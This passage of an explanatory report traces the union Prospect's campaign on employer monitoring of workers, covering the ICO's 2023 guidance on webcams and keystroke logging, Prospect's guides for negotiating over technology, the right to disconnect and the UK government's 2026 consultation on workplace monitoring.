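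The ICO was firmest about webcams, saying that employers are "particularly unlikely" to be able to justify capturing webcam pictures or footage through a worker's device. In one example, an employer finds that a few remote workers started later than their timesheets showed, and responds by giving senior managers automatic webcam images of staff. The ICO considered this likely to break the law, since the employer could check log-on times and ask the workers to explain any discrepancy. The ICO's position falls short of the ban on home webcam monitoring that Prospect wanted from the government.

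The guidance is less discouraging about keystroke monitoring. The ICO listed it among examples of high-risk processing, which an employer must not begin without a DPIA. It also noted that typing rhythm can count as biometric data if it identifies a person. The draft's section on DPIAs had no such list. The ICO's examples also included monitoring that could cost a worker money, such as performance management, which came close to Pakes's 2020 argument that data used in decisions on pay and promotion should count as high-risk.

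The ICO also suggested that employers "could" use aggregated reports that show trends without identifying individuals. Microsoft had adopted a similar design for Productivity Score after the 2020 protests. But the ICO held employers responsible for compliance and said they should not assume that software they buy complies with the law.

### How much was Prospect's doing?

Prospect called for new guidance in December 2020, and the ICO published guidance less than three years later. But the ICO's existing Code explained a law that Parliament had replaced in 2018, so the ICO would have had to update it eventually. Labour, other unions and many of the 144 respondents to the call for views also wanted changes, and employers wanted to know what they were allowed to do. The campaign may have led the ICO to act sooner or give monitoring a higher priority, but the ICO's stated reasons do not show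 this.

The clearest sign of union influence is that the final text mentions trade unions. The ICO added the mention after a consultation in which some respondents called for more involvement of workers' representatives. Only one union replied, and it may or may not have been Prospect. Most of the rest was already in the draft, which the final version "substantially follows", according to the law blog Global Workplace Insider. The blog also predicted that some organisations would have to review how they approve new monitoring, partly because the ICO now expected them to consult workers. If so, the word "should" in the guidance may have changed some employers' behaviour without giving Prospect the duty it wanted.

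The guidance has changed little since. By July 2026 the online version of the ICO's *Employment practices and data protection* carried a notice that the data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 were in force, but its warning about excessive monitoring still had the 2023 wording. The Act relaxed the restrictions on fully automated decisions, so the ICO's advice on those is the part most likely to need rewriting. The ICO says employers "should" consult workers, and the Act did not make this a requirement. Ministers consulted on the wider question of new rules from 8 July to 30 September 2026, but Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that they had not identified a preferred approach.

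## What has Prospect asked of employers and ministers?

Prospect has asked employers to consult staff before introducing monitoring, and to settle the rules in agreements with unions. It has asked ministers for a right to disconnect from work, a possible ban on camera monitoring in homes and a legal obligation on employers to consult. Ministers have not legislated for any of these, but in 2026 the government sought views on the legal obligation.

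### A guide to impact assessments

While lobbying the regulator in late 2020, Prospect also wanted its representatives to use existing law. Prospect's *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, a short guide dated November 2020, explains how to question an employer's DPIA. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), whose director signed the letter to Elizabeth Denham, helped produce the guide with support from Trust for London, a charity. IFOW (2020) announced it on 11 December, the day after the letter.

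Prospect advised that almost any technology for monitoring or evaluating staff would need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). It told representatives that they needed to prove only that a risk existed, not what the harm would be, and that the employer could not rely on an assessment by the software's manufacturer. It suggested they start by asking which DPIAs the employer had already done on staff data and whom it had consulted.

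The guide is weaker on the duty to consult. Prospect quoted Article 35(9) from "the controller shall" onwards, omitting the preceding words "where appropriate". Those words appear in a nearby summary of the ICO's advice, but an employer with a lawyer could easily rebut a representative who relied on the quotation.

### The 2022 guide for union representatives

Prospect published a broader guide on 15 February 2022, according to Computer Weekly's *Union pushes for collective bargaining around technology and data*. Pakes said at the launch that governments would always be behind on regulating technology, so it was up to unions to protect workers. Prospect's *Digital technology*, dated December 2021, divides the union's approach into consultation, negotiation, challenge and organising.

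Consultation begins with getting information. During a DPIA, Prospect suggests asking the employer:

- why it is collecting the data, where the data comes from and what it will do with it;
- what risks it has found, for individuals and for the staff as a group, and how it could reduce them;
- how it will review the system, and how it will tell the union about data breaches;
- if it has decided not to consult the union, or not to do a DPIA, what its reasons are.

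In the last question, Prospect accepts that an employer may sometimes have grounds not to consult. Elsewhere in the guide, it says employers must consult "in all cases where workers' data is extracted", which is more than the law requires.

Other laws besides data protection also help. A recognised union, meaning one that the employer negotiates with by agreement or because the law requires it, can ask for information it needs for bargaining, such as planned changes in working methods. If the employer refuses, the union can complain to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that rules on such disputes. In a workplace without a recognised union, employees can request formal arrangements for information and consultation if 2% of them support the request.

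Negotiation is meant to produce a collective agreement, which is an agreement between an employer and a union covering a group of workers. Prospect wants these agreements to cover technology as they cover pay. A "technology agreement" sets rules in advance for any new system, and Prospect's checklist for one includes:

- union involvement from planning and buying a system through to reviewing it;
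- a standing committee or working group to examine particular proposals;
- assessments of the effects on equality, health and the quality of work;
- limits on monitoring, and a way for workers to challenge it;
- human review of automated decisions;
- retraining for people whose jobs change.

The agreement should also stop the employer from collecting data for one purpose and using it for another, or at least provide strong safeguards. This is probably the most useful clause for workers who are already monitored. Prospect had dealt with cases in which employers used data from productivity software in performance reviews without consulting the staff or the union.

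Prospect uses "challenge" to mean campaigns, such as its Microsoft petition, and lobbying for changes in the law. Organising means building up the branch. Prospect says a dispute about technology is a good reason to talk to a colleague who has not joined, and advises branches to meet regularly so that negotiators can bring real examples of members' concerns.

The guide's case histories show mixed results. Northumbrian Water agreed with its unions to install telematics, which track vehicles and how people drive them, and added an app that gave drivers full access to their own data. At BT Group, Prospect members set up a committee on data rights and obtained some assurances about monitoring, but important issues remained unresolved when Prospect wrote the guide.

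New software at the Animal and Plant Health Agency set which farms field staff visited and in what order, and the Prospect branch worried that managers would also use it to monitor performance. The agency abandoned the software because staff planned their visits more efficiently without it. The union's objection does not seem to have been the deciding factor.

Lina Dencik signed Prospect's 2020 letter to the ICO, but she and her co-authors later warned in *What do data rights do for workers?* (Dencik et al., 2024) that data rights could distract unions from broader structural changes at work. A union can win a better DPIA and still have no influence over staffing or workload. Prospect partly addresses this by treating the DPIA as a way into collective bargaining, but that works best where an employer already negotiates with a union.

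### How a representative could respond to keystroke logging

Suppose an engineering company with 1,000 staff wants to count the keystrokes of everyone who works from home, with managers citing worries about productivity. A representative following Prospect's guides would ask to see the DPIA before anyone installed the software. The ICO has listed keystroke monitoring as high-risk since 2023, so the company could not reasonably say it did not need a DPIA.

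The representative would next ask whether the software only counts keystrokes or also records the text, who will see the figures, how long the company will keep them, and whether the vendor stores them abroad. The representative would also ask for the company's lawful basis. If the company cited consent, the representative could object that consent is seldom valid at work.

Then the representative would ask whether the software could achieve its purpose. An engineer who spends the morning checking drawings types very little, so a low keystroke count might reflect careful work. The company could instead look at missed deadlines or use totals for whole teams. Members could give examples from their own jobs, which would be more persuasive than a general complaint about privacy.

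If the company still wanted the software, the union could try to negotiate conditions. A reasonable agreement might allow only team totals, forbid recording text, require deletion after a month and keep the data out of appraisals and disciplinary cases. It might also let staff see their own data, as the drivers at Northumbrian Water can, and commit the company to a joint review after six months.

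The company could refuse all of this. A recognised union could then use its right to information, and workers could authorise the union to complain to the data protection regulator for them. If the union was not recognised, 20 employees could request formal consultation arrangements, which would take time. None of these steps would give the union a veto, so the company could go ahead if the DPIA was sound and the monitoring lawful.

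### Why Prospect did not oppose all monitoring

Prospect's guides assume that some monitoring is acceptable. Pakes took that view in 2020, when he rejected blanket opposition because the tools and jobs were so varied. Natural Resources Wales, for example, consulted unions about a system that tracks people working alone so that colleagues can find them in an emergency. Prospect welcomed the system as protection for staff in dangerous situations, such as patrols against illegal fishing. The same location data could be oppressive if a manager used it to time someone's breaks.

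Prospect also represents software engineers and data analysts, some of whom build systems that collect and analyse data. Opposing the technology outright would have put the union in conflict with some of these members when it wanted to recruit more people like them.

The November 2021 poll helped with that recruitment. Prospect launched its sector for tech workers the day the poll came out, and said it was putting monitoring "front and centre" of the drive to unionise the industry, alongside discrimination, long hours and pay. Prospect had probably already planned the launch and used the poll to get it into the news, since Opinium had finished its interviews only two weeks earlier. ITPro, however, reported that the findings had prompted the campaign.

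The sector now operates more like a conventional union. Prospect's *Union for tech workers* lists a vote by Nokia's UK staff in favour of recognising the union, reported in October 2026. Prospect announced an access agreement with Google in November 2026.

### The right to disconnect

Prospect's first big request to ministers after the pandemic began was for a right to disconnect, which would require companies to negotiate with staff and agree on times when they could not contact them about work. This would not limit monitoring directly, but Prospect campaigned on both monitoring and out-of-hours contact as ways work had spread into the home.

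Prospect's *Two-thirds of UK home workers back a ‘Right to Disconnect’, poll shows* (2021) reported that 66% of home workers supported a right to disconnect. Among all workers, 59% were in favour and 17% against, and Conservative voters supported it by 53% to 22%.

The same April poll found that 30% of remote workers were doing more unpaid hours than before the pandemic. It also found that 35% thought their work-related mental health had got worse, and 42% of those blamed this at least partly on being unable to switch off. This last group makes up about 15% of all remote workers, a much smaller share than wanted the new right.

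Prospect wrote to Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, asking him to consult on the idea before an expected Employment Bill, which the Conservative government never introduced. Labour took office in 2024. That December a minister, Justin Madders, said a "right to switch off" would come through a statutory code of practice instead of Labour's Employment Rights Bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Conditions of Employment* (2024). He promised a full public consultation.

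In March 2025, Restaurant Online's *‘Right to switch off’ to be ditched as Government makes changes* (2025) relayed a report in The Times that the government was dropping its plan for a right to switch off. Officially, the plan still exists in a vaguer form. When an MP asked in July 2026 for a timetable for the right and its code, the government replied only that it was gathering evidence "before progressing steps to ensure workers can disconnect". The answer, in UK Parliament's *Conditions of Employment* (2026), gives no dates and does not mention a code.

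### Webcams and the Employment Rights Bill

In November 2021 Prospect called on the government to consider banning camera monitoring in people's homes. The ban would have made it illegal for employers to check on workers by webcam outside meetings and calls. Workers would not have had to argue about whether each use was proportionate. The ban would mostly have made the ICO's later view of webcams a firm rule.

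Labour's Chi Onwurah supported tighter regulation and said that no worker should be subject to digital surveillance without informed consent. Prospect itself would soon warn its representatives that employees can rarely give free consent, which makes consent an awkward test. A ban would not depend on consent, so an employer could not get round it by asking staff to sign a form.

Prospect did not repeat the request when Labour's Employment Rights Bill reached MPs. Its detailed submission to the bill committee did not mention the monitoring of workers (Prospect, 2024). This is probably because the union was commenting on the bill clause by clause, and Labour had made its promise about workplace surveillance in a separate policy document, the *Plan to Make Work Pay*.

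Prospect's main request on technology was for unions to have digital access to workers, for example through email, the intranet or Slack. The draft bill gave unions access only to physical workplaces, which would have been little use for reaching the 13% of people who worked entirely from home.

Prospect also told MPs that existing duties to consult staff about redundancies were too weak. Employers who broke them faced a maximum award of 13 weeks' pay per employee, usually months later, and could budget for it. The union wanted courts to be able to stop dismissals until employers had consulted staff properly. This criticism became relevant to monitoring in 2026, when the government proposed a similar model.

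### The government's three options

The UK government finally consulted on monitoring from July to September 2026. *Make Work Pay* (2026) covers "workplace monitoring technologies" (WMT), which it defines as digital tools that employers use to collect, track or analyse information about workers, or to make decisions from it. The definition includes keystroke logging, webcams and software that allocates shifts. Any new rules would apply in England, Wales and Scotland.

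| Option | New obligation on employers | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory code of practice, with guidance | None, but tribunals would take the code into account | Up to 25% more compensation if a worker wins a relevant claim |
| Legal duty | Consult and negotiate, with a view to agreement, before introducing monitoring | A tribunal claim, possibly leading to a financial award |
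| Guidance alone | None | None beyond existing law |

In the government's example of how the code would apply, an employer starts logging keystrokes without properly explaining why, then uses the data to dismiss someone. If that person wins a claim for unfair dismissal and the tribunal finds that the employer unreasonably ignored the code, an award of £12,000 could rise to £15,000. But a worker who dislikes the logging and stays in the job would have no claim under the code. Many gig workers would also get little from it, because they are not employees and cannot claim unfair dismissal.

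Under the legal duty, employers would have to involve unions, or elected representatives where there is no union, early enough for them to influence the decision, but would not have to reach agreement. The government also describes a lighter version, in which employers would provide information, invite comments and record how they had considered those comments. This would be fairly close to what the ICO already recommends, but it would be legally required.

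None of the options includes Prospect's proposed webcam ban. The closest is a question about whether employers should need agreement before proceeding "in specified high-risk cases".

The government gives estimates of how common workplace monitoring is that range from 20% to 85%, and links to Prospect's 2022 survey among its sources. The 20% figure may well come from that survey, even though its sample of tech workers was small and self-selected. The government also treats the ICO's 2023 poll and the 2025 survey of managers as evidence that monitoring has increased, although they measured different things.

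### Should consultation be a legal duty?

The strongest argument for a duty is that employers would have to discuss monitoring with staff before it began. Staff could then point out that the data was inaccurate or that the software misrepresented their work while changes were still easy to make. Under a code, the main sanction would come only after an employer had treated someone unlawfully. A duty would also apply to employers who ignore guidance, whose workers most need the protection.

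The most obvious objection is the cost to businesses. A large company may have personnel managers and regular meetings with unions, but a business with 15 employees may have neither. The government suggests a duty could apply only where there is a recognised union. This would spare most small businesses but also exclude most of the workers who have nobody to speak for them.

It may also be hard to say when the duty begins. Redundancies are distinct events, but monitoring often arrives through pilots, updates and new features. Microsoft, for example, added Productivity Score to software that many employers already used. Consulting on every update might never end, but vendors could avoid a rule that covered only new products by adding monitoring to old ones. One solution would be to require consultation whenever monitoring is high-risk or its purpose changes significantly, both of which the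 government lists as possible triggers. Employers already have to identify high-risk uses for a DPIA, so this would add less work than a new test.

The government also worries that long negotiations could slow the adoption of useful technology, since it wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. But it accepts that excessive monitoring is associated with lower motivation and higher staff turnover, and that early discussion can prevent disputes. It has also suggested a time limit on consultation, which would deal with much of the concern about delay. Passing the necessary legislation would still take longer than issuing a code or guidance.

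A duty to consult could be worth little if it is poorly enforced. The government suggests the kind of award used in redundancy cases, which Prospect had told MPs was too weak. It also asks whether tribunals should be able to suspend monitoring until the employer has consulted properly. Suspension would be much closer to what the union wanted for dismissals, and harder for a rich employer to ignore.

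The TUC responded on 28 September. Its *Make Work Pay* calls consultation and negotiation a prerequisite for fair and effective adoption of technology, and holds ministers to Labour's promise to require both "at a minimum". Only the legal duty would fully keep that promise, yet the government says doing nothing remains "a legitimate outcome". The TUC's evidence includes a 2020 survey of 7,500 Prospect members, in which more than 70% had no confidence in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. This supports the case for consultation, although the survey covered only union members, and technology in general rather than monitoring specifically.

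The CBI, a leading employers' group, shares some of the unions' concerns. According to Prospect, it had by 2021 urged companies to keep AI under human oversight and to let staff challenge unfair bias. This was advice on good practice, which employers can accept without accepting a legal duty to negotiate.

Prospect's policy goes further than any of the three options. In its 2022 guide, the union called for a legal obligation to consult workers and unions, and for "co-determination", in which employers and workers decide together how to develop and use technology. Under the government's proposed duty, the employer would still make the final decision.

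Prospect also has a place on the government's advisory panel on AI and the future of work. It wrote again about the tracking of keystrokes, screen activity and productivity in a news item on 9 November 2026, after the consultation had closed. The government has promised to publish a response to the consultation but has not set a date.
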